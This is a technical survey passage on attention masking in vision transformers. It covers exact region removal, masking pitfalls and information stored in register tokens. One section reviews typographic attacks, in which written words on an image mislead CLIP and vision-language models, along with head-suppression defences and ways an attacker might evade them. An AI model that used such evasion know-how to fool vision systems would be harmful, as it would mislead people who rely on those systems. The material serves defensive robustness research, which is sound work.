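- Patches must not overlap. Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh (2022), in *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training*, cut CLIP's patches at shorter intervals to get a finer grid. If 16-pixel patches start every 8 pixels, most pixels lie in four patches, and the mask has to cover all four. Resizing an image causes a similar problem, because it blends pixels across the region's border.
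- Attention must be the only step that moves information between tokens. Some networks also run convolutions over the grid of tokens or merge neighbouring tokens between layers, and both can carry the region's content past the mask.
- The mask must apply to what the class and register tokens read. If it covers only the scores between patches, the class token can read the collar in one layer and the fur can read the class token in the next.
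- The readout must leave out the tokens in $R$, which still hold the region's content.
- The mask must not depend on the region's pixels. The definition compares $r$ and $r'$ under the same mask. If a segmentation network draws the mask from the image, changing the collar may change the mask too.

The last condition matters for the two-stage design of Aniraj and colleagues, in which one network processes the whole image and selects regions for a second network. The second network can't access the discarded background, but the background can still affect the answer by influencing which regions the first network selects.

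### Zeroing the weights after the softmax

An engineer might instead set the collar's weight to zero after the softmax. This removes the collar's value vector from the output, but the collar's score has already reduced the other weights by adding to the softmax denominator.

With a red collar that scores 2, the fur token's remaining weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to 0.36. If the collar were blue and scored 0, they would be 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, which add up to 0.80. The collar's weight is zero in both cases, but the head's output is more than twice as large when the collar is blue. A later layer could use that difference to tell the colours apart.

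Dividing the remaining weights by their total solves the problem because the collar's score then cancels, making the result identical to a hard mask. Covert and colleagues included masking after the softmax in their comparison of ways to withhold patches. They note that vision transformers often implement dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, in this way.

### Which direction to block

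In the attention matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$. The proof requires zeros only where the row belongs to $U$ and the column to $R$. What the region's own tokens attend to then has no effect on the tokens outside it.

The simplest sufficient mask therefore blocks whole columns. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, use one for robots. Their starting point is a vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements. A camera on the robot's wrist always has the gripper in view, so a model trained with one gripper does badly with another. Cloak hides the gripper by adding to every score the term

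$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ belongs to the gripper}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

in every attention layer of the vision encoder. It applies the same mask in the network behind the encoder, where the instruction and the robot's state interact with the image tokens. Without this second step, that network could read the gripper's content directly from the gripper's own tokens.

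Piseno and colleagues compute the mask from the robot's joint positions and a 3D model of its parts, so it doesn't depend on how the gripper looks. They trained with a two-jawed gripper and then attached a five-fingered hand. With the hand, the masked model completed 81.8% of the task stages on average, against 54.4% for the same model without masking. With the original gripper, the two were about equal, at 88.0% and 89.3%. Leaving out the wrist camera, which also hides the gripper, lowered the score with the original gripper to 36.5%. A second, external camera stayed unmasked in all of these tests, so Cloak removes the gripper only from the wrist view.

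Blocking only the region's rows in the attention matrix is a mistake. It stops the collar token from attending to the fur tokens, which can still attend to the collar. Code that swaps rows and columns makes this mistake without raising an error.

Aniraj and colleagues block both directions, so that attention to and from the discarded tokens is zero. For the kept tokens this gives the same result as blocking columns. But it creates a numerical problem, because a discarded token that may read nothing has a row made only of minus infinities. Its softmax is

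$$\frac{e^{-\infty}}{\sum_m e^{-\infty}}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which has no defined value. A computer returns the special value NaN, "not a number", and zero times NaN is again NaN. In the next layer, the kept tokens multiply the discarded token's value vector by a weight of zero and become NaN too. One undefined row can thus ruin the whole output even though no kept token attends to it.

Using minus one billion instead of minus infinity hides the problem. Adding the same number to a whole row doesn't change its softmax, so in exact arithmetic the discarded token would get its original weights back. In single precision, numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so rounding erases ordinary scores and the token gets equal weights on everything. The kept tokens still don't attend to the discarded ones, but the discarded token attends to the image again. To avoid both problems, a program can let each discarded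 token attend only to itself, or set its attention output to zero.

Masking only columns leaves no row empty as long as at least one token stays unmasked. The class token can always attend to itself, so a model that has one can process a fully masked image without producing NaN.

### Dropping the tokens

Another option is to delete the region's tokens. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, turn every patch into a token, add the position embeddings, and only then drop the tokens of the unwanted region. This way, each remaining token keeps the position embedding of its original place in the grid. Numbering the tokens after the deletion would give every remaining patch after the first deleted one the embedding of an earlier position.

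Dropping the blocked tokens has the same effect on the kept tokens as a hard mask on the blocked columns in every layer, because the formula for $o_i$ above sums only over $U$. Zeroing the weights after the softmax and renormalising also gives the same result, as does masking both directions if the program handles the empty rows. These four procedures can differ only in rounding.

Dropping patches takes less computation than masking them. Dropping half of 196 patches leaves 99 tokens, including the class token, and cuts the number of attention weights per head from 38,809 to 9,801. Masking saves no computation in an ordinary implementation, because the network computes all the scores and then overwrites some of them. But images processed together need the same number of tokens, so dropping a different number of patches from each image causes a problem. Covert and colleagues use masks for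 this reason, and Jain and colleagues pad the shorter lists with dummy tokens, which they then mask.

Jain and colleagues wanted a better way to test what a model does when part of an image is missing than the usual method of painting that part black. Painting also satisfies the definition of removal, since the output no longer depends on what was there, but it adds a black shape that the model may react to. When they blacked out half the patches of photographs at random, the predictions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted toward a few unrelated answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A small vision transformer showed no such shift when they dropped half its tokens. Blacking out pixels also did much less harm in the vision transformer than in the ResNet, so part of the difference comes from the architecture, but dropping tokens did even less harm.

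They also tested LIME, a method that explains a prediction by repeatedly hiding parts of the image. When they ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would. Token dropping avoids this source of disagreement because it uses no fill colour. Blurring, another common choice, leaves some of the content visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many photographs showed after blurring them entirely.

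Covert and colleagues also withheld patches, in their case to compute Shapley values, which give each patch credit for a prediction by averaging its effect over many combinations of other visible patches. After they fine-tuned their classifiers on incomplete images, masking attention and blanking out patches worked about equally well, so a network can learn to overcome the disadvantage of blanking.

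*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also discards tokens to measure their influence. It tries attention maps as a substitute that needs less compute, but recommends them only for rough visualisation.

### A mask that starts one layer late

If the mask leaves out even one layer, the proof fails. The small network from before has a collar token, a fur token and a class token. Suppose one number in each token represents the collar's colour. In the collar token, it starts at +1 if the collar is red and −1 if it is blue. In the other two tokens, it starts at 0. Suppose also that attention copies this number unchanged and that the feed-forward steps do not change it.

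Layer 1 has no mask. The fur token puts a weight of 0.20 on the collar, and the class token puts none. In layer 2, a hard mask stops every token from attending to the collar. Without the mask, the class token would have put 0.10 on the collar and 0.30 on the fur, so with the mask it puts 0 on the collar and 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 on the fur.

| | Red collar | Blue collar |
|---|---|---|
| Fur token after layer 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
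| Class token after layer 2, mask in layer 2 only | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Class token after layer 2, mask in both layers | 0 | 0 |

The sign of a single number identifies the colour, although the class token put no weight on the collar in either layer. The induction fails because the fur token already depends on $r$ when it enters layer 2.

Masking only the first layers also fails, because the collar's token keeps its content in the residual stream and a later layer can still attend to it. Leaving a single head unmasked can have the same effect. A particular network might not use the gap, but only a test on that network could show this.

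Late masking lets the whole image through the network and discards the unwanted features at the end. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) writes it as

$$\mathbf{y}=g\left(h(\mathbf{x})\odot \mathbf{m}'\right)$$

where $h$ is the network up to its final patch tokens, $\mathbf{m}'$ is a grid with 1 for each object patch and 0 for each background patch, and $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position. The final part, $g$, averages the result over the grid and classifies it. The background's own tokens are gone, but in a 12-layer model the object's tokens have had 12 chances to read them. Aniraj and colleagues note that attention-based methods typically work this way, with one part of the network producing the mask and another the features.

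The averaging step can also reveal the size of the mask. An ordinary average divides by all 196 positions, including those set to zero. If only 20 patches belong to the object, the averaged vector is about a tenth as long as the average over the object alone. Dividing by 20 instead avoids this.

Early masking cuts the region off from the first layer onward. Unlike late masking, it guarantees that the region is completely blocked, provided it meets the conditions above.

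### Masks that apply to only one reader

Much of the work on masked attention aims to use CLIP to describe one object in an image. CLIP normally produces a single vector for the whole image, which can be compared with a text's vector. To get a vector for one object, researchers let a class token attend only to that object's patches, so the region to ignore is everything outside the object.

In *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization*, Li and colleagues try to find the box around the object that a phrase such as "red bucket" describes. They divide the image into small areas of similar colour and give each a region token, which starts as a copy of the class token. In every layer, the region token attends only to itself and the patches in its area. But the patches still attend to the whole image, so by layer 2 a patch inside the bucket can hold content from outside it, which the region token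 then takes in.

Ding, Wang and Tu (2023), in *Open-Vocabulary Universal Image Segmentation with MaskCLIP*, use a similar token for each object but also let it attend to the ordinary class token, which has attended to the entire image, because the surroundings help to identify some things. When they painted out everything except an area of floor, CLIP labelled it as a skyscraper. With the extra tokens, CLIP correctly labelled it as floor. On a benchmark with 150 categories, the overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 13.8 to 14.9 out of 100. The context may not explain all of this gain, because painting also produces images with blank backgrounds, which Ding and colleagues note are rare in CLIP's training data.

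Leaving the patch tokens alone is also faster, because all the objects can then share one pass through the network. Describing 100 areas took Ding and colleagues about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds when they painted and processed the image separately for each area. Strict masking could also handle all the areas in one pass if they don't overlap, by blocking attention across every boundary. Overlapping areas would need separate copies of the patches they share, because a patch that attends to both areas would carry content between them.

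Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TextRegion*, mask even less. They use CLIP and similar models without any training and get the outlines of objects from SAM 2, a segmentation model. Only in the last attention layer do they replace the class token's weights with the values of the mask:

$$y_r=\sum_i m_{r,i}\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$, and $m_{r,i}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the patch belongs to object $r$. Patches outside the object have zero weight, but every earlier layer has processed the whole image.

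They act this late because the value vectors match CLIP's text vectors well only at the end of the network, by which point the patches have had many layers to mix. Pooling the value vectors of the last layer scored 28.7 on COCO-Stuff, a benchmark for labelling every part of an image, compared with 18.2 for the second-to-last layer and 0.2 for the fifth from the end.

The mixing causes visible errors. In one picture, TextRegion labelled a bed as a cat because many of the bed's patches held information about the whole image. Xiao and colleagues filter out such patches by comparing each patch with the others inside and outside its object:

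$$S_i=\frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{j\in P_r}\cos(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{|P_{\neg r}|}\sum_{k\in P_{\neg r}}\cos(x_i,x_k)$$

where $P_r$ holds the patches of the object and $P_{\neg r}$ all the others. They discard a patch if $S_i$ is below 0.07, meaning that it resembles its own object hardly more than the rest of the picture. On COCO-Stuff this raised the score of a large SigLIP 2 model from 22.4 to 23.7, but that of a Base-size CLIP only from 26.9 to 27.0. The filter catches patches whose content is mostly global. A bed patch with a small trace of the cat would still pass.

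Xiao and colleagues also compared hard and soft masks and found almost no difference (28.5 for hard, 28.7 for soft). This comparison is little help in judging leakage, because both masks act after the patches have mixed and they differ mainly at the edges of objects.

| Method | What cannot read the region | Where | Does the readout depend on the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late masking | Only the final average | After the last layer | Yes |
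| Xiao and colleagues | The object's pooled token | Last attention layer | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | The region token | Every layer | Yes, through the patches |
| Ding and colleagues | The object's extra token | Every layer | Yes, through the patches and the class token |
| Piseno and colleagues | All tokens | Every layer and the network behind the encoder | Not on fully masked patches of the wrist view |
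| Aniraj and colleagues | All tokens | The second network | Only through the choice of mask |
| Covert and colleagues | All tokens | Every layer | No |
| Jain and colleagues | All tokens, because the region's are gone | Every layer | No |

The methods in the upper half of the table are useful for naming objects, where some context is welcome, but not for showing that a prediction came from the object alone.

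### What gets past an exact mask

**The region's own tokens.** A mask on columns doesn't erase anything from the masked tokens, so an average over all the patches still includes their content. With a masked background, this can be most of what the classifier receives. If 150 of 196 patches are background, they make up 77% of the average. Covert and colleagues therefore change the average to

$$z=\frac{1}{|U_p|}\sum_{i\in U_p}x_i$$

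where $U_p$ is the set of kept patches. Token dropping needs no such correction, provided the average divides by the number of tokens that remain.

A network can learn to infer the outline and position of the missing region from the position embeddings of the kept tokens. If the mask follows the object's outline, the shape of the hole can be good evidence of what was there, for example a dog. This doesn't contradict the proof, which holds the mask fixed while the pixels inside it change.

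Covert and colleagues encountered the effect when they tested their explanations by deleting the patches with the most credit and measuring how fast a classifier's accuracy fell. A good explanation should make it fall quickly. When they retrained the classifier on images with these deletions, accuracy fell more slowly for their method than for several competitors. They suspected that the deleted patches traced the object's shape, which let the classifier identify the object. Retraining without position embeddings supported this, because accuracy then fell fastest for their method, at least while only a few patches were missing.

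Piseno and colleagues vary the outline during training so that the model can't rely on it. They attach one or two random rounded bars to the edge of the mask and cut one or two discs out of it. A model trained with the gripper's exact outline completed 65.1% of the task stages with the five-fingered hand, compared with 81.8% for the model trained with varied outlines. Each result comes from 48 trials and has a standard error of four to five points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. With another two-jawed gripper, whose outline is more like the original, the scores were much closer, at 83.2% and 85.1%. The outline may not explain the whole difference, because cutting out discs also trains the model on parts of the grid that the gripper would otherwise always cover.

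**Partly covered patches.** A token mask can't be finer than the patch grid, so it needs a rule for patches at the region's edge. Cloak masks a patch if more than half of its pixels belong to the gripper. Its patches have 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, so a patch with 98 gripper pixels stays unmasked. This rule can miss a thin object entirely. An upright leash 6 pixels wide covers at most 96 of the 256 pixels in a 16 × 16 patch, so the rule would mask none of it.

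Jain and colleagues drop a patch if any part of it belongs to the region, which satisfies the proof. Ding and colleagues' mask marks what the token may read, and it counts a patch as part of the object if even one pixel belongs to the object. The token can therefore read a patch with one pixel of the object and 255 pixels of background.

The strict rule also removes some of the surroundings, which for a robot can include the object between its fingers. Piseno and colleagues list hidden objects near the gripper as a limitation even with the majority rule, and suggest smaller patches as a remedy.

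Another way is to combine masking with painting. During training, Cloak covers the gripper's pixels with a shifted copy of the same image before it applies the mask. This hides the gripper in partly covered patches and where the random discs reopen the mask. When the robot is in use, Piseno and colleagues skip the painting and only widen the mask slightly, so some pixels at the edge of a new hand can still reach the model. Painting over the region during use as well would make the kept tokens independent of it without hiding more of the surroundings, but the model would then receive some painted pixels along the edge.

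## Switching off the attention heads that read a region: written text in CLIP

Masking a region requires knowing its location. To make CLIP ignore a kind of content wherever it appears, an engineer can instead keep every patch and switch off the attention heads that carry that content to the class token.

The best-studied case is written text. CLIP's training on captions taught it to read as well as to recognise objects, so a note with the word "pot" stuck on a melon can make it answer "pot", which is called a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, credits the discovery of these attacks to Goh and colleagues in 2021 and reports that the attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average in the SCAM benchmark. Some models lost much more accuracy, including one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which fell from 99.1% to 40.1% in *SCAM* (2025).

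### How Dyslexify finds the heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five CLIP models, from a Base model with 144 attention heads to a "bigG" model with 576. They selected photographs of 100 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each one. Every image then had two labels, one for the object and one for the written word.

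Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where information about the written word reaches the class token. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on that token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. A probe shows what a classifier can read from a token, which may differ from what the model uses. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the first half of the network, then jumped, passing 99% at the last layer in all five models. Within a layer, the attention step usually raised both accuracies and the feed-forward step usually lowered them, so the researchers searched only among attention heads.

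Next they scored each head $h$ by how much of the class token's attention to the patches goes to patches with text:

$$T_h=\sum_{\text{images}}\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A^h_{gj}}{\sum_{j\in\text{patches}}A^h_{gj}}$$

Here $g$ is the class token, and the denominator leaves out its attention to itself. They added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that had almost no text of their own, then computed the score on these images. In a 14 × 14 grid, those rows hold 14% of the patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would average 0.14 per image. In the Base model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy jumped only after the layers that contain these heads.

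The last step chooses which heads to switch off, trying them one at a time from the highest attention score to the lowest. After switching off each head, the procedure measures accuracy on clean and on attacked images. If accuracy on attacked images doesn't rise, it switches the head back on. If the head helps, it stays off, provided that clean accuracy remains less than one percentage point below the original model's. The search ends at the first helpful head that breaks this limit, or after ten unhelpful heads in a row.

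### What switching off a head does

Let $C$ be the chosen set. The attention step then becomes

$$x_g'=x_g+\sum_{h\notin C}W_O^h\sum_j A^h_{gj}v^h_j,\qquad x_i'=x_i+\sum_{h}W_O^h\sum_j A^h_{ij}v^h_j\quad(i\neq g)$$

The class token receives no output from the chosen heads, whether that output would have carried information about text or about something else. Patch tokens still receive the output of every head.

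Hufe and colleagues also varied the suppression gradually. The highest-scoring head in the Base model attends more to the patches when an image contains text, and more to the class token itself when it doesn't. (It also responded to some supposedly text-free photographs that turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.) In each chosen head, they set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and scaled its weights on the patches to add up to $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, a head passes on only the class token's own value vector. The attacks weakened steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that these heads help to cause the errors, since only the amount they took from the patches changed.

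### Robustness gained and accuracy lost

The table gives percent accuracy on the images with printed words and the change in accuracy on the same kind of image without them.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked, original | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred instead | Clean images, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| Large | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 |
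| Huge | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 |

Accuracy also improved on images unlike those used in the search, rising by 9 to 31 points on three other sets made up largely of photographs with words on sticky notes. On ordinary images, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, when the Large model classified types of aircraft. The method also worked on a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of images, added text lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%.

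Blurring the text worked better than switching off heads at every model size. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found before CLIP processed the image. The blur removes most of the word from the pixels, so that information never reaches any token. In the G model, the attack lowered accuracy by 36.5 points. Blurring recovered 32.9 of those points, and switching off heads recovered 22.1. Dyslexify has the advantage of changing the model once and adding no work after that, while the detector has to run on every image.

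### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs thousands of labelled images to test each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use no object labels. They also oppose ranking heads by attention weight, because a head can attend strongly to a text patch and pass on something other than the word. They argue that this makes attention weights a noisy guide, and that the noise grows as models get deeper.

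For each layer in the last fifth of the model, they first train a small auxiliary network on ImageNet images without labels. This network breaks down each head's output into a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One feature might respond to Siamese cats and another to lettering.

Liu and colleagues' first score, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of all pairs of images that most activate a feature. A cat feature scores high because the pictures that activate it look alike, while a text feature scores low because its pictures may show a bottle, a book cover and a street sign. They switch off heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

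The second score measures whether text patches drive a feature. If $w$ is the feature's direction and $g_j=v_j\cdot w$ is how strongly token $j$'s value vector points that way, the head activates the feature by $b=\sum_j A_{gj}\,g_j$. Differentiating through the softmax gives the effect of raising one attention score:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_{gj}}=A_{gj}\,(g_j-b)$$

Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.6 on a text patch and 0.4 on a patch of fur. In one head, the text patch has $g=1$ and the fur has $g=0$, so $b=0.6$ and the text patch gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the other head, the $g$ values are reversed, so $b=0.4$ and the text patch gets −0.24. Dyslexify's attention score is the same for both heads. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive results and compare their average over text patches with their average over other patches. This requires images with text added in a known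 place, and object labels only for a small set used to tune the threshold.

They set $\alpha$ to 1 in the chosen heads. The next table shows accuracy averaged over five models of the same sizes. Hufe and colleagues also tested on three of the sets, RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT. The last column uses pictures to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited-in text |
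|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, original figures with more data | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The results for single models fit the objection about depth. The rerun of Dyslexify did better than the Clarity Score in six of eight comparisons on the Base and Large models, but worse in eleven of twelve on the three deeper models. However, the two methods differ in more than how they rank heads, and the Clarity Score is also less accurate in a bigger model. When Liu and colleagues suppressed heads one at a time, the rank correlation between a head's score and its effect was 0.71 in the Base model and 0.40 in the Huge one. They don't report the same correlation for attention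 weights, which would have tested the objection directly.

The choice of heads matters. Suppressing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 13 to 23 points. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same late layers changed it by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points.

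Its main drawback was that the bigG model lost 3.3 points on clean images. Liu and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when it contributes much more to the class token than it usually does on text-free images. The score also depends on which images are used to compute it. When the same five words were used across all the images, the score's correlation with the heads' effects in the Base model fell from 0.61 to 0.17, because CLIP treats images that contain the same word as similar.

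An attacker who knows about the defence may still get around it. The chosen heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to real words, so changing the word or the font is unlikely to help. Liu and colleagues list handwriting, extreme warping and very faint text as plausible ways to evade these heads. Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against their defence, arguing that nobody can optimise printed text with gradients. That is a weak reason, since an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions.

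### What is left in the class token

Neither method removes the text in the sense of $z(r,u)=z(r',u)$. Most of the network's heads are outside $C$, and they still read the text patches and write to the class token.

Hufe and colleagues used a probe that read the word from the final class token with over 99% accuracy. Such a probe could measure what remains after the heads are switched off, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues report training or running one at that point. The closest evidence is the models' answers.

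Hufe and colleagues showed the altered models pictures of single words and had them choose the matching word from a list. With the short list of 50 words per picture, where guessing would give 2%, the Base model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the bigG model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. This is a heavy loss for anyone who needs CLIP to read, but accuracy this far above chance shows that a good deal of information about the word still reaches the class token, at least when the word fills the picture.

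The errors that remain under attack are further evidence that the written word stays in the class token. In an earlier paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues chose heads with a similar attribution score, using random directions instead of learned features. After the intervention, their five models still answered with the written word for 7% to 31% of images, depending on the model and dataset. On Disentangling, which has 19 categories, the Base model's answer was the object for 88.3% of images and the written word for the other 11.7%. In the other four models, at most 0.6% of answers were neither the object nor the written word. If the word had disappeared from the class token, the mistakes would have spread over the other categories.

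### What is left in the patch tokens

Dyslexify changes the patch tokens very little. They are identical to the original model's up to the first layer with a switched-off head, and after that they change only by attending to the altered class token. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that a typical patch token has 300 to 700 active features and that some spatial information remains in the last layer, so these tokens have plenty of information to pass on.

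This matters for language models that receive an image as patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues name LLaVA, which builds on CLIP, as a case where text could bypass their defence. Without any defence, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA fell from 97.5% to 58.4% in *SCAM*. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) searches such language models for the heads that retrieve written text, and treats the patch tokens covering the answer as the correct source.

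Liu and colleagues tried a stronger intervention on seven models of this kind, setting the output of the chosen heads in the vision encoder to zero for *every* token. Accuracy under attack rose by at most 2.4 points. In Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the success rate of attacks on the easiest questions fell only from 48.4% to 47.4%, and zeroing random heads worked just as well. Results for three InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. With these heads off, the word is still present in the residual streams of the tokens for the patches that show it.

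Even overwriting those tokens may not be enough. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-9B to read words hidden in the large shapes of a picture. They replaced every image token over the letters with the average of the image's other tokens before the tokens entered the language part of the model. The model still read 87.0% of the words, down from 90.5%. When they also replaced two rings of neighbouring tokens, 38% of the image in total, it read 71.5%. Replacing the same number of random background tokens had no such effect. Some of the word had probably spread to neighbouring tokens in the vision encoder, but the experiment can't show how much, because the replacement tokens are identical and form the shape of the letters, so they also spell the word.

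## Content already copied to other tokens

An attention mask applied only from a later layer onward does not remove information that other tokens copied from the region in earlier layers. The amount that remains depends on how far the information had spread by then, and some of it may be in tokens far from the region.

### Background patches that store the whole image

Darcet and colleagues identified the overwritten background tokens by their norm, the length of the vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens have a norm below 100 after the last layer, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens start to differ from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They usually occur at patches that look like their neighbours.

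Linear probes could identify a patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens revealed more about the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, probes identified the type of aircraft 17.1% of the time from one ordinary token, 79.1% from one high-norm token and 87.3% from the class token. The token for a patch of empty sky can therefore hold enough information to identify the aircraft beside it. A mask that blocks only the aircraft's patches, and only in late layers, would leave that copy in place.

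*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated the test on the same DINOv2 model. Classifying ImageNet photographs from a single high-norm token was 68.3% accurate, compared with 50.0% from an ordinary token. The gap was about 10 points in two smaller models, a Base-size OpenCLIP and a medium-size DeiT3, so this kind of storage isn't limited to very large networks. However, ordinary tokens did better than high-norm ones in PVTv2, which shrinks its grid of tokens between layers. Attention maps don't reliably identify the storage tokens, because some tokens in the Large DINOv2 model received very high attention without having a high norm.

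### Registers and the class token in large models

In models with register tokens, the registers take over this storage. Lappe and Giese measured how much the class token still takes from the patches in four DINOv2 models with registers, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the last layer, the class token attended mainly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones. In the largest model, the split varied widely across images, and for some the class token gave patches almost no attention.

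A large attention weight can carry little content, so Lappe and Giese also computed the last layer's attention output with the weights on all registers set to zero, and again with the weights on all patches set to zero. They compared each result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

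Each row of $X$ holds one image's normal features, and the same row of $Y$ holds that image's altered features, both with the average over all images subtracted. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the similarity between each pair of images, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 1 if both sets of features give the same pairwise similarities up to an overall scale.

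In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same pattern as the full output. In the largest model, the patches matched it poorly, and the registers alone came much closer. For one photograph, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total attention output, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Lappe and Giese note that not every image is so extreme.

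The class token can play the same role in a model without registers. In the largest DINOv2 model without registers, the class token was already close to its final state one layer before the end, and the content it had accumulated outweighed what the last layer added from the patches. Blocking a region only in the last layer would therefore come too late for most of the class token's content in this model, but not in a Base-size one.

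These experiments compare all patches with all registers, so they don't trace information from a single region. A register might hold the type of scene but nothing about a dog's collar. It is even disputed whether registers differ between images. The register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, which makes it look constant, but Lappe and Giese explain that a few huge entries dominate this figure. The normalisation before the attention step shrinks those entries, and the smaller ones can still vary with the image.

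*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to equate attention with stored content. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of attention from many other tokens. Some sinks have a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing. Other sinks have a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to many tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, most registers that acted as sinks had very small value vectors.

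Fesser and colleagues took sinks with ordinary value vectors and swapped in the sink's value from a different image. This changed the final patch tokens much less than swapping in the value of an ordinary token, so most of what these sinks added was the same for every image. This doesn't contradict the results for the class token, because they measured the effect on patch tokens, and only in heads with a strong sink.

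A high norm is also an unreliable sign of stored content, so each register needs its own test. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify an image from single registers in an image generator. Accuracy was about 0.9 for some registers and 0.02 for others, and it was lowest for the registers with the highest norms.

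### When masking the storage tokens changes nothing

One experiment seems to show that such tokens store no global information. *Understanding multi-view transformers* (Stary, Gaubil and colleagues, 2025) studied DUSt3R, which reconstructs a 3D scene from two photographs. The researchers trained a probe to predict the 3D positions of a patch's pixels from its token. In the second block of the decoder for the second photograph, four of the twelve heads attended to the same few tokens for every query token. The researchers suspected that these were high-norm tokens that stored the relative position of the two cameras. They blocked attention to five of them in the four heads, but the probe's reconstruction hardly changed. They concluded that these tokens play no essential role in storing and transmitting global information.

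The experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. It covers four heads in one block and one pair of photographs of a hydrant. That pair was easy for the model. Stary and colleagues' probes showed that the rotation between the cameras was already correct after the first block, so the patch tokens had this information before the masked layer. The other eight heads and all the other blocks could still attend to the five tokens. If the value vectors of these tokens were close to zero in the four heads, removing them would change little there, whatever the tokens contained.

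Redundancy can also hide a token's role. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers with their averages in a small DINOv2 model that had four. Replacing one register lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by only about 0.01, but replacing a second as well dropped it to about 0.50. Someone who tested each register separately would have concluded that none of them mattered.

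Varma and colleagues also removed individual features from the tokens. Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity by 48%, but removing the five least active lowered it by 47%. These nearly equal drops look like a general breakdown and don't show which image content the registers held. Doing the same to high-norm patch tokens in the small model without registers lowered the similarity by only 0.31%. That is weak evidence about storage in larger models, because *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found no clear high-norm outliers in this small one.

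### Attention knockout in vision-language models

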